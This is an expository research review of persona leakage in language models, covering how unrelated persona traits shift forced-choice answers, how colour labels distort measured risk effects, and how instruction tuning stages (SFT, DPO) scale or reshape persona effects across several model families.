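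The evidence is narrower than the number 477 suggests. The worlds contain only 40 different questions, and the random values never appear in the prompt, so worlds that share a question are nearly repeats. A second test is more convincing because it uses 160 new non-target questions, in four sets of 40, along with 40 target ones. Two of the sets vary the persona's risk appetite. One offers a choice between vivid and muted colours, and the other between red and blue at equal saturation. The remaining two vary the persona's patience (willingness to wait for a larger reward). One offers a choice between audible and damped sounds, and the other between horizontal and vertical layouts.

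| Model | Unstated | Direction stated | Neutrality stated | Vivid/muted | Red/blue | Sound | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 0% | 51% | 40 | 3 | 31 | 8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 76% | 0.3% | 58% | 40 | 0 | 12 | 40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 79% | 0% | 81% | 40 | 39 | 13 | 38 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 93% | 0% | 79% | 40 | 18 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 0% | 67% | 40 | 33 | 30 | 4 |

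The percentages are shares of questions whose answers shifted, and the last four columns show how many of 40 questions shifted when the prompt stated neutrality. In two of the models, stating neutrality didn't reduce the overall share.

If models match intense people with intense options, that could explain why every question about vivid and muted colours shifted in every model, but it can't explain why patience affects the choice between a horizontal and a vertical layout. The links also vary a great deal between models. OLMo-2 shifted on all 40 layout questions and no red-or-blue ones, so a finding about leakage between two particular attributes in one model may not hold for another.

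Stating a direction doesn't always prevent shifts either. In a different prompt format, Qwen3.5-9B shifted in 64 of 320 directional comparisons, while the other four models shifted in at most 4. In the held-out worlds, up to 13% of worlds still shifted when the user held the preference only "somewhat".

Stating neutrality on the other preference mostly leaves the original association in place. In 1,240 cases, a world shifted both when the other preference was unstated and when it was stated as neutral, and the two shifts had the same direction in 1,237 of them.

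Stating a strong preference can considerably reduce persona leakage, but a ceiling effect makes the reduction look larger when leakage is measured by TV. In OLMo-2, the average persona effect on the non-target answers in the held-out worlds was about 9.2 in log odds when the prompt left the other preference unstated, 6.7 when it stated neutrality, and 1.0 when it stated one of the two strong preferences. That strong preference also moved the answers to log odds of about 9 in favour of the preferred option, where an extra 1.0 barely changes the probability. Leakage under neutrality was more than 60 times as large as under this preference when measured by TV, but about seven times as large in log odds.

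Stating which way an unrelated preference goes can also weaken the intended effect. When the prompt said the user preferred muted colours, the models made fewer risky choices, as if that preference were a sign of caution. On the ten new risk questions that went with the vivid-or-muted set, OLMo-2 kept only 12% of its original persona effect. Leakage between colour and risk can evidently run in both directions. Researchers who specify every background trait to hold it constant may therefore weaken the effect they want to measure.

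### Instructions and self-reports

Ren and colleagues tried several other ways to stop the leak. Paraphrasing the neutral statement didn't reliably work. Putting a detailed life story before the prompt didn't reliably work either, and 40.5 to 71.1% of the held-out worlds still shifted.

They also compared instructions in GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, using risk-seeking, flamboyant and frugal personas. An instruction counted as a success if it removed most of a persona's influence on a task without much weakening the target effect. Telling the model not to let the disposition affect unrelated choices succeeded in 5 of 31 cases. Limiting the disposition to decisions about risk or money, and adding that the user otherwise had ordinary, understated tastes, succeeded in 23. The second instruction works better because it tells the model which tastes to use in unrelated choices. This is useful to someone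 who wants a risk-taker with ordinary tastes, but it doesn't produce a risk-taker with no particular preference in those choices.

The models usually recognise the neutral statement. Ren and colleagues asked them which preference the description stated, with the two directions, indifference and "not stated" as the possible answers. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 90%, but its choice still shifted with the persona. In another 262, the answer was correct and the choice was stable. Most of these models would therefore pass the common comprehension check of asking participants to repeat an instruction. The same researchers' attention-blocking experiments suggest that the persona influences the model later, when it compares the options.

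### Colour labels on an investment

Ren and colleagues showed how leakage into an unrelated choice, such as that of a phone case, can distort the result a study is about. They wrote 60 questions in which a user chooses between a volatile fund and a stable one. They defined the risk effect as the risk-seeking persona's probability of choosing the volatile fund minus the cautious persona's. Each fund's brochure had a colour label, and they stated in the prompt that the colours were random and that the user had no colour preference.

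The risk effect averaged 0.950 across five models when the volatile fund had a vivid label and the stable fund had a muted one. It fell to 0.695 when the researchers swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

| Model | No labels | Volatile fund vivid | Volatile fund muted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.990 | 0.982 | 0.446 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.492 | 49.9 |
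| Gemma-2-27B | 0.970 | 0.938 | 0.682 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.972 | 0.840 | 0.872 | −3.2 |
| Mean | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.695 | 25.5 |

The average hides the difference between the three models with large gaps and the two with almost none. Qwen2.5's gap might be small only because its risk effect is too strong for a colour preference to overturn.

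An equation with two terms shows how a leak can produce this pattern. Let r be +1 for the risk-seeking persona and −1 for the cautious one. Let c be +1 when the volatile fund has the vivid label, −1 when it has the muted label, and 0 without labels. The log odds of choosing the volatile fund are then

z = a·r + b·r·c

The first term is the effect of risk appetite on the investment choice itself. The second is the leak, which gives the risk-seeking persona a preference of strength b for vivid colours. This favours the volatile fund only if that fund has the vivid label. The cautious persona has the opposite colour preference.

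The persona effect is 2(a + b) with the original labels and 2(a − b) with the swapped ones. The difference, 4b, is an interaction between persona and label as defined in the previous section. In this equation, the effect of risk appetite on investing is a in both cases, so the entire interaction comes from one attribute leaking into colour preference. Someone who saw only the fund choices might wrongly conclude that brochure colours change how strongly people's attitude to risk guides their investments.

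Suppose a is 3 and b is 2. The log odds for the two personas are then ±5 with the original labels and ±1 with the swapped ones, so the risk effects, measured as differences in probability, are about 0.99 and 0.46. These happen to be close to OLMo-2's figures.

The example also shows why using each labelling half of the time and averaging the results isn't enough. Without labels, the log odds would be ±3 and the risk effect 0.91, but the average of 0.99 and 0.46 is only 0.72. Because of the ceiling, the helpful label adds less than the unhelpful one takes away, whereas in log odds the two would cancel exactly. The real averages are similar, with a mean of 0.82 over both labellings, compared with 0.98 when the brochures have no colours.

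Vivid labels did not change Qwen3's or Gemma-2's judgements of financial risk, so the gaps for these two models can't be explained by the labels making funds seem riskier. The labels did change OLMo-2's judgements, by 9.2 percentage points, so perceived risk may explain part of the largest gap in the table. The models identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, so they were not misreading the funds. Even when the prompt explicitly told them to ignore the brochure colour, the average gap was 17.9 points.

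### Leakage before and after tuning

All of these results come from tuned models. Ren and colleagues write that the leakage tracks the pretrained base checkpoints, but their measurements on base models were narrower than this claim suggests.

One study gave seven base models and their tuned versions the same 47 questions, answered on a seven-point scale, under 14 persona descriptions ranging from risk-seeking to frugal to punctual. It measured how far each persona moved each answer from the one given without a persona, then correlated the base model's shifts with the tuned model's. The squared correlation (R²) was between 0.62 and 0.81 for the six larger pairs and 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. A persona's effect on the base model's answers therefore predicts its effect on the tuned model's answers fairly well.

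This correlation supports the idea that much of the pattern exists before tuning, but it is little evidence about leakage. It pools all 47 questions, and 30 of them are about risk, which makes them target questions for a risk-seeking persona. Two models that agreed about investments and disagreed about wallpaper could still have a high R². R² also doesn't show whether tuning changes the size of the shifts, since it would be exactly 1 if tuning tripled every shift.

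Base models from other families predicted the tuned models' shifts about as well, with R² between 0.66 and 0.77. Models from different developers therefore share much of the pattern, probably because their training text is similar. Ren and colleagues didn't run the neutral condition on any base model, so their study doesn't show whether the neutrality gap exists before tuning.

An earlier study did compare leakage in base and tuned models. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for cases where an unrelated word in the prompt influences the meaning of the output more than it should. Given a prompt about a man who likes yellow, GPT-4o completed the sentence about his job by making him a school bus driver. In another example, the completion for a man who likes koalas gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite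 food.

To measure this, they wrote 109 prompts containing such a word and paired each with a control prompt that left it out. For the koala example, the control is "His favorite food is". Software judges which of the two outputs is closer in meaning to "koalas". The pair scores 1 if the koala prompt's output is closer, 0 if the control's output is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The leak rate is the average score as a percentage. A model without leakage should have a rate of about 50%, because either output is equally likely to be closer.

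| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The tuned model leaked more in all five pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the 13B pair. Two other similarity measures gave the same ordering. Gonen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that tuning rewards specific, informative answers over generic ones, and that a leaked detail makes an answer more specific.

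These are early results on models from 2023 and 2024, and they don't show that tuning strengthened the associations themselves. The leak rate measures how often an output is closer to the word, not how much closer. A base model that often goes off topic will have a rate nearer to 50% simply because its outputs are noisier. In most of the Llama models, the rate was also higher at lower temperatures, so multiplying all the logits by the same factor, which changes the probabilities in the same way as lowering the temperature, could raise it too. Gonen and colleagues had no target questions, so their data can't show whether intended effects grew as much. Human judges confirmed leakage in GPT-4o and the tuned Llama 3 70B, but they didn't rate any base model.

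### Names, favourite colours and accuracy

Leakage can also affect whether an answer is right. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine tuned models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Before each question, the prompt assigned the model an attribute irrelevant to the task, either one of 12 names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or one of six favourite colours.

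Depending on the model and the type of detail, these personas had a statistically significant effect on 14 to 59% of the tasks. The largest losses were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

These figures describe the worst case. For each task, Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared accuracy without a persona with accuracy under whichever name or colour did worst. The lowest of 12 noisy scores will usually be below the baseline even if no name has a real effect, so the share of affected tasks is probably too high. Another analysis avoids this problem by estimating the average effect of each type of persona, and it still found a significant drop. However, the baseline had no persona, so some of the drop may come from adding a persona sentence to the prompt, whatever name or colour it contains.

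Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not influence their answers, or having them answer first without a persona and then revise. These methods made the two models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust but reduced the performance of the smaller ones. They tested no base models, so their study can't show whether instruction tuning caused the problem.

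### Error or reasonable inference

Calling all of this leakage assumes that the answers should have stayed the same, but real people's traits are often correlated, so a model that has to guess one trait may reasonably base its guess on another. Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether semantic leakage is surprising, given that models learn associations. Ren and colleagues accept that shifts in an unstated preference don't violate any instruction. They also left questions about food and travel out of their main results because a link between those tastes and risk-taking seemed plausible.

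Some of their experiments support the inference view. In one, the prompt included 16 examples of other users, each with a target attribute, such as attitude to risk, and a taste in something else. When the two went together in the examples, leakage was 79 to 94 percentage points. When the examples linked them the other way round, the leakage clearly reversed in four of the five models. Both results are what we would expect if the models estimate one trait from another. But when the examples showed no link, shifts of 20 to 35 points remained. Sixteen examples may be too few to outweigh a strong prior.

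In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five tuned models personas that each specified only a mood, occupation, personality or political view, then checked whether the models also showed consistent traits in the other three categories. They often did, especially in mood and personality. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to social stereotypes and to the models' own defaults. Only the stereotypes involve leakage, because a model that makes economists, nurses and pilots all cheerful by default isn't responding to the occupation.

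The inference defence holds only if risk-takers really do prefer vivid phone cases, and by about as much as the model's answers suggest. Testing this requires data from real people, which Ren and colleagues did not use. The defence also doesn't seem to explain the accuracy results, since liking green is no evidence that someone is bad at algebra.

The neutral condition partly addresses the possibility that models infer a colour preference from the persona, because it describes the user as having no leaning between vivid and muted colours. "No consistent leaning" could still describe someone whose taste varies from day to day, but models' answers also shifted when the user was described as indifferent between the two finishes.

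But an indifferent person still has to take one of the phone cases, and nothing in the prompt determines which. A cautious person with no colour preference might choose pewter as the safer option, while a risk-taker with no preference might choose tangerine for fun. Both would fit the description, even though their choices would depend on risk appetite. The neutral condition tests whether the choice stays the same, which an experimenter may well need to know, but a change doesn't prove that the model has misread the person.

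Ren and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on this objection. In one, they let the models answer that the user was indifferent. This reduced Qwen3's average TV on one set of colour questions from 0.97 to 0.26, so much of its shift came from being forced to choose. Gemma-2's TV stayed at 0.94. OLMo-2's shift almost disappeared, but its persona effect on the questions about risk also fell by 87%, which suggests that it chose the new option too often.

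The other test gave the indifferent user a rule of breaking ties by taking whichever option came first, so a cautious user and a risk-taker should make identical choices. Qwen3 and Mistral followed the rule only 62 to 83% of the time, and answers to 6 to 18 questions in each set of 20 still shifted with the persona. Because the prompt stated how to break ties, an unstated tie-breaking rule can't explain these shifts. However, the test covered only two models, and their failures may reflect a general weakness at following rules.

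## What instruction tuning does to the size and pattern of persona effects

Gonen and colleagues found that tuned models leaked more often than their base models, but a leak rate doesn't measure how strongly an unrelated detail affects an answer. Zhou and colleagues measured this strength in log odds before and after tuning, and used the measurements to test shared scaling, the hypothesis that tuning multiplies every persona effect by the same number. If shared scaling holds, tuning can make leakage larger or smaller, but it doesn't change which attributes leak into which answers.

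### 57 attributes and seven checkpoint pairs

The attributes fall into 12 categories and range from age, gender and country to sleep quality, leisure interests and how someone handles conflict. Zhou and colleagues expressed them in 287 one-line statements, such as "You use a wheelchair for mobility". Each prompt gave the model one statement and one forced choice between A and B, in the same layout as the café example. The experiment therefore measures each attribute alone and can't detect interactions between attributes.

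The questions cover three tasks: agreeing or disagreeing with an opinion, choosing between two activities, and judging whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The researchers used 181 questions to fit their gains and kept 45 new ones for testing. Pairing every statement with every question gives about 65,000 prompts per checkpoint. The researchers created all the questions for the study and didn't test them on people first.

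The seven pairs are Llama 3.1, OLMo-2, Olmo 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Tülu 3, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For OLMo-2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published intermediate checkpoints, the main comparison is between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. For the other four, it is between the base model and the final model. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so these two pairs differ only in their tuning.

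### Fitting and testing a gain

Let x be a persona effect in the base model and y the same effect, on the same question, in the tuned model. A gain g predicts that y will be g times x. Here are some invented effects for two attributes on two fitting questions from a single task:

| | Base effect (x) | Tuned effect (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite, question 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Risk appetite, question 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
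| Gender, question 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Gender, question 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best gain is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, (y − gx)². It has a simple formula:

g = Σxy / Σx²

For risk appetite, this gives 1.60 / 0.80 = 2.0, and for gender 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. Shared scaling allows only one gain for all four rows, 1.70 / 1.00 = 1.7. This is much closer to the gain for risk appetite because larger effects count for more in a sum of squares. The real calculation also weights the data so that each task and each category of attributes has equal influence.

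Zhou and colleagues compared a single shared gain with a separate gain for each of the 171 combinations of attribute and task. Separate gains always fit the original questions at least as well as a shared gain, since they could all take the same value, so the test is how well they predict results on new questions.

Suppose that on a new question the base effects are 0.5 for risk appetite and 0.3 for gender, and that the tuned effects turn out to be 1.1 and 0.2. The shared gain predicts 0.85 and 0.51, while the separate gains predict 1.0 and 0.15. The score for each set of predictions is

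Q² = 1 − Σ(y − prediction)² / Σy²

Q² is 0.873 with the shared gain and 0.990 with the separate gains, an improvement of 0.117, or 11.7 points (one point is 0.01). A perfect prediction would score 1. A score of 0 means the prediction is no better than assuming personas have no effect on the tuned model, and a negative score means it is worse.

The example also shows why a uniform change in temperature can't give separate gains an advantage over a shared one. If a lower temperature doubles every log odds in the tuned model, every value of y doubles. The refitted gains and their predictions double too, with the shared gain rising to 3.4 and the separate gains to 4 and 1. Every squared error is then four times as large, but so is Σy², so neither score changes. The same argument applies to any positive multiplier in either model, but not to distortions that are stronger for some questions than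 for others.

### Larger effects, but not uniformly larger

After tuning, the average size of a persona effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair, so tuning can weaken persona effects overall or make them several times stronger. In Qwen2.5, the typical effect grew about fivefold, from 1.17 to 5.97 log odds.

Such differences may arise because developers train some models more heavily than others to obey system prompts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compared six tuned models and found that expert personas had larger effects in those with more of this training. These models lost more accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gained more on safety tests. But the models came from different developers, so other differences between them could explain the pattern, and none was a base model.

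The effect of instruction tuning also varies by attribute, which averages don't show. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened the persona effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. Efforts to train out gender stereotypes might explain this, but Zhou and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. Across the seven pairs, effects generally kept the same direction after tuning.

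Shared scaling is still a fairly good first approximation. Multiplying the base model's persona effects by a single gain accounts for most of the pattern in the tuned model, with a Q² of 0.62 to 0.79 on the new questions. This is roughly what we would expect from the persona selection model.

The next table shows how much separate gains improved on this. The intervals account for the choice of fitting and test questions and for making seven comparisons. The last two columns give the root mean square prediction error in log odds.

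| Pair | Improvement in points | Interval | Error with one gain | Error with separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3.10 | 1.34 to 4.32 | 1.054 | 1.010 |
| Tülu 3 | 2.11 | −0.09 to 3.41 | 1.094 | 1.053 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.28 | 0.15 to 2.07 | 3.204 | 3.113 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.13 | −0.33 to 2.15 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3 | 0.87 | −0.39 to 1.81 | 3.271 | 3.218 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.07 | −3.46 to 1.97 | 1.026 | 1.025 |
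| OLMo-2 | −0.02 | −1.50 to 0.96 | 1.079 | 1.080 |

Only Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 have intervals entirely above zero. If we treat the fitted gains as fixed and count only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, the intervals for Tülu 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are also entirely above zero.

Even the clearest improvement is small. In Olmo 3, where the typical persona effect after SFT is 1.72 log odds, separate gains reduce the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds. If the true probability of answer A is 50%, an error of 1.054 would put the prediction at 74.2%, and an error of 1.010 would put it at 73.3%. Either method leaves a lot of uncertainty when predicting a tuned model's answers from its base model.

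Separate gains remove only about 8% of the squared error that shared scaling leaves in Olmo 3. Most of the remaining change varies by question in ways that the attribute and task don't help predict. The remaining change must also include any persona effects that tuning created from nothing, since gains can't represent those. The lack of a clear improvement in OLMo-2 therefore means that these gains didn't capture the unevenness, not that tuning scaled all of its persona effects equally.

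We also can't tell directly from the results whether tuning increased leakage relative to intended effects. A gain covers all the questions in a task, whether or not the attribute is relevant to them. If tuning tripled the effect of risk appetite on decisions about money and left its effect on leisure choices unchanged, the gain for decisions would combine the two.

### How robust the result is

Zhou and colleagues also tried simpler sets of gains. In Olmo 3, gains that varied only by attribute improved on shared scaling by 1.84 points, and gains that varied only by task by 1.09. Gains that summed an attribute term and a task term improved on it by 2.61 points, most of the 3.10-point improvement from the full set. SFT seems to have changed how strongly the model responds to particular attributes and, separately, how strongly it responds to personas in particular tasks. The task differences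 are evidence of an interaction between attribute, task and stage even on the multiplicative reading.

Extra gains can also make predictions worse. In Llama 3.1, gains by attribute improved the score by 0.83 points, but gains by task lowered it by 1.10, and the full set scored almost the same as shared scaling.

Olmo 3's advantage held up in every robustness check. It was 3.13 points when the tuned model received its prompts through a chat template, and 3.55 when the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. It was 2.04 on another 45 questions written by an AI with no access to the results. The researchers also left out the six attributes with the largest effects, in case those few were behind the result, and the advantage was 2.44 points.

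Qwen2.5's estimate stayed positive in all four checks, but its interval included zero each time. Tülu 3 and Qwen3.5 showed a clear advantage on the additional questions. The evidence that tuning rearranges persona effects predictably is therefore strong for one model and suggestive for three others. It does not address whether one model's gains would help predict another's.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, also found uneven scaling. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how much individual attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, contribute to it. In the later layers, the heads' contributions were almost the same in the base and tuned models, with a slope of 1.01 between them. In the earlier layers, the slope was 1.33, and the ten strongest heads in the tuned model contributed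 more than twice as much as the same heads did in the base model. Sycophancy isn't a persona effect, but these results show that tuning can amplify one part of a mechanism while leaving another nearly unchanged.

### SFT and DPO

OLMo-2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 have public checkpoints after each stage of tuning, so Zhou and colleagues could compare the stages. For each stage, they fitted a single multiplier and expressed its squared error as a percentage of the squared error from predicting no change. A low percentage means that scaling explains most of the change in that stage.

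| Model | Stage | Error left after scaling | Q² with one multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Base to SFT | 63% | 0.787 |
| | SFT to DPO | 31% | 0.969 |
| Olmo 3 | Base to SFT | 97% | 0.639 |
| | SFT to DPO | 27% | 0.936 |
| | DPO to final | 97% | 0.990 |
| Tülu 3 | Base to SFT | 64% | 0.755 |
| | SFT to DPO | 22% | 0.962 |
| | DPO to final | 97% | 0.983 |

The percentage alone can mislead. Olmo 3 has a figure of 97% in two stages, but for different reasons. In the final stage, persona effects hardly changed, so a multiplier had almost nothing to improve. In the SFT stage, they changed a great deal, but the best single multiplier is about 1.17, which is too close to 1 to help much. The Q² column distinguishes the two cases.

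In all three models, multiplying the earlier persona effects by a single number approximates the result of DPO much better than that of SFT. This may be because DPO changes the effects less. If a stage barely changes them, the old effects will predict the new ones well, whatever happened to the pattern. Measuring the fit relative to each stage's own change makes the comparison fairer, but small changes might still be easier to approximate by scaling. In Tülu 3, the typical change during SFT was 126% of the typical effect beforehand, compared with 68% during DPO, so the smaller changes during DPO could explain some of the difference in that model.

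It is much weaker for Olmo 3, where the two stages changed persona effects by similar amounts, 89% for SFT and 87% for DPO. Once the effects were scaled by the best multiplier, the remaining change was 88% for SFT but only 45% for DPO. DPO made the effects 1.8 times as large on average and mostly kept their pattern. This is only one model, though, and even there DPO did more than scale the effects. DPO also always came after SFT, so perhaps any second round of training would mainly amplify what the first had produced.

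An experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bears on this question of order, though it concerns the models' own opinions rather than assigned personas. Liu, Xu and colleagues took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They used SFT to produce 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with leanings from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then trained each version again.

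A second round of SFT could bring all 11 versions to an even split, using a mixture with 40 to 60% of its answers from one party. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started. DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to bring a strongly partisan version back to the middle. Both methods were used as the second round of training here, so training order can't fully explain why DPO preserves more of the existing pattern.

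The training data may be another reason. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout tuning. SFT on real chatbot conversations raised one model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. DPO on a popular preference dataset then changed the share of any stance by at most 13 points on the three tabulated topics.

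Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in such datasets usually differ in length, tone or style, and seldom in stance. The datasets therefore give DPO little signal for changing the model's stances. When they built a dataset of answers with opposite stances, DPO changed the model's stances much more. It strongly reinforced stances the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way towards stances it rarely took.

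DPO's formula adds an amount to the log odds of one answer over another, and nothing in the formula makes that amount proportional to the existing log odds. An answer's reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the factor by which training raised its probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The amount added to the log odds of A over B is therefore the difference between their rewards divided by β. For all persona effects to grow 1.8-fold, training must have added the most where the effects were already largest. This may have happened because the preferred answers in Olmo 3's data were more decisive versions of what the model would have said anyway. A preference dataset with a lot of role-play might change the pattern of persona effects instead of scaling them, and the results from the three models above don't rule this out.

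### Persona fidelity in free writing

All of the gains were measured on forced-choice questions, and a model that favours the right answer letter may still be poor at writing in character. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with interviews, essays and social media posts. Each of its 15 personas was high, neutral or low on one of five personality traits. For extraversion, the personas were "extroverted", "neither extroverted nor introverted" and "introverted".

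GPT-4o rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. A sentence was in character if its rating fell in the third of the scale that matched the persona. Internal consistency measures how little the ratings vary within one text, and retest consistency measures how similar they are when the model repeats the task. The study included two matched pairs:

| Model | Sentences in character | Internal consistency (0 to 1) | Retest consistency (−1 to 1) | Valid sentences, by task |
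|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 41% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 50 to 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 65% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 68 to 95% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 41% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 51 to 58% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 58% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 88 to 93% |

The tuned models did better on every measure. The scores understate their advantage, because a model that ignored its persona would still score about 33%. It would write the same mixture of high, neutral and low sentences for all three personas of a trait, and each sentence would match one of the three. The base models scored only 8 percentage points above this level, compared with 32 for the tuned Llama and 25 for the tuned Mistral.

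But the base models also produced far fewer valid sentences, meaning sentences that GPT-4o could rate on the trait. Shin and colleagues left invalid sentences out of the scores, so the comparison covers only about half of what the base models wrote. They take the low share of valid sentences as a sign that base models are worse at following instructions. If so, part of the gap in fidelity may come from base models failing to do the task rather than from weaker persona effects.

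One way to separate the two is to produce a persona without asking the model for it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, identified the weights that matter most when a model processes text showing a given trait, then switched off many of the others. With a wealth-seeking persona, the tuned version of Llama 2 13B scored between 0.5 and 5 percentage points higher than the base version, depending on the method. This small difference fits the idea that tuning mainly helps a model pick up a persona from its instructions. However, the comparison covers only one trait, and Shin and colleagues used a different model and test.

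Fidelity in tuned models also depends heavily on the persona. GPT-4o kept 93 to 98% of its sentences in character for the high personas, depending on the task, but only 43 to 82% for the low ones and 19 to 40% for the neutral ones. When the persona was neither open nor close-minded, its sentences still averaged at least 4 out of 5 for openness. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences pushes models towards socially desirable traits. They don't break down the base models' scores by persona, so we can't check whether these differences existed before tuning.

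Such a push would not show up in the gains, because a shift that is the same for every persona cancels out of the persona effects. A tuned model can therefore have larger persona effects than its base model and still be unable to play a close-minded person convincingly.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models have trouble adjusting their answers to information in the prompt, such as examples of how someone responds (in-context steerability). Base models were very hard to beat at this. The tuned Gemma and Qwen models were also worse calibrated than their base versions in all ten comparisons, meaning their probabilities were a poorer guide to how often each answer was correct. A researcher who describes a persona through sample answers instead of stated traits may therefore get better results from the base model.

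## What happens when attributes are combined with each other and with tasks

The gains in the previous section come from personas with a single stated attribute. Most persona prompts give several attributes, and the same persona answers many kinds of questions. An attribute's effect might stay the same under these conditions, or the other attributes or the task could weaken, strengthen or reverse it.

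### A country and a preference

Zhou and colleagues tested one combination of attributes in six of their checkpoint pairs. Each persona had a country, either the United States or India, and a preference about risk, planning or social life. The preference was relevant to some questions and unrelated to others. A taste for risk, for example, would be relevant to a question about investing, but a habit of planning each week in advance would not. The researchers used 24 questions and varied the strength and phrasing of the preference, the order of the country and the preference, and the order of the answers.

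The ratio is the typical size of the country effect when the persona also includes a relevant preference, divided by its typical size when the persona includes an unrelated one. A ratio below 1 means that the country has less influence alongside a relevant preference than alongside an unrelated one. The table shows the factor by which this ratio changed with tuning.

| Pair | Ratio multiplied by | Interval |
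|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.45 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.86 | 0.69 to 1.06 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.13 | 0.90 to 1.61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.97 | 1.59 to 2.52 |

In Tülu 3, for example, the ratio was 1.18 in the base model and 0.76 after tuning.

This tests for an interaction between country, relevance and training stage, because a uniform gain would leave every number at 1. But the four clear results differ in direction, even though Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 come from the same developer. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base model, and only Tülu 3 shows a clear change. But their intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the two tuning procedures had different effects.

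The ratio alone can't show that tuning taught three of the models to ignore nationality when more useful information was available, because it would also fall if the country effect grew next to unrelated preferences. Some of those unrelated preferences, the ones about risk and planning, also changed the answers. A matched control with non-demographic cues did not establish that countries affect the answers differently from other information about a person.

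Combining attributes doesn't always change much. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues combined 16 psychological attributes with five countries, and gains learned in some country contexts remained useful in others.

### One trait inside a full profile

Zhou and colleagues used both very short descriptions, consisting of a country and a preference, and long ones from DeepPersona, a system that generates detailed profiles of fictional people. In the long profiles, they either replaced one field, such as the person's worldview, or inserted a line about one psychological or emotional trait, and left everything else unchanged. The longest prompt had 3,836 tokens.

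Traits lost nearly all of their influence inside a profile. In the base models, they kept 2.2 to 9.9% of the effect they had as one-line personas. A trait that shifts an answer by 2 log odds on its own would shift it by only 0.04 to 0.20 inside a profile, which moves a probability of 50% to between 51 and 55%. In the tuned Qwen models, traits kept slightly more of their effect, about 9 to 12.5%.

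Under the additive definition, this is a large interaction between the trait and the rest of the profile. The length of the prompt or the position of the trait might explain it more simply than the model having worked out how the trait fits with the rest of the person's life.

A longer profile could weaken the effect of each statement in it. Suppose a model represents a person as a weighted average of all the statements about them. A statement on its own gets all of the weight, but in a profile of 40 equally weighted statements it gets one fortieth, so an effect of 2 log odds shrinks to 0.05. The reduction is the same whatever the other 39 statements are about.

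Position could have a similar effect. The one-line persona comes right before the question, while a line in the middle of a profile may come hundreds of tokens earlier. A model that uses distant text less would show a weaker trait effect even if it interpreted the profile correctly.

The attributes could also interact in meaning. If a profile describes someone who has just lost their savings, that could change what it means for them to be comfortable with risk. If it describes a mountaineer, a line about risk might add little that the profile didn't already imply. (The researchers excluded profiles whose remaining text repeated the edited attribute, but a profile can imply a trait without stating it.) Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Doing so would require adding the same amount of irrelevant text to a one-line persona, and moving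 the trait to different places in the profile.

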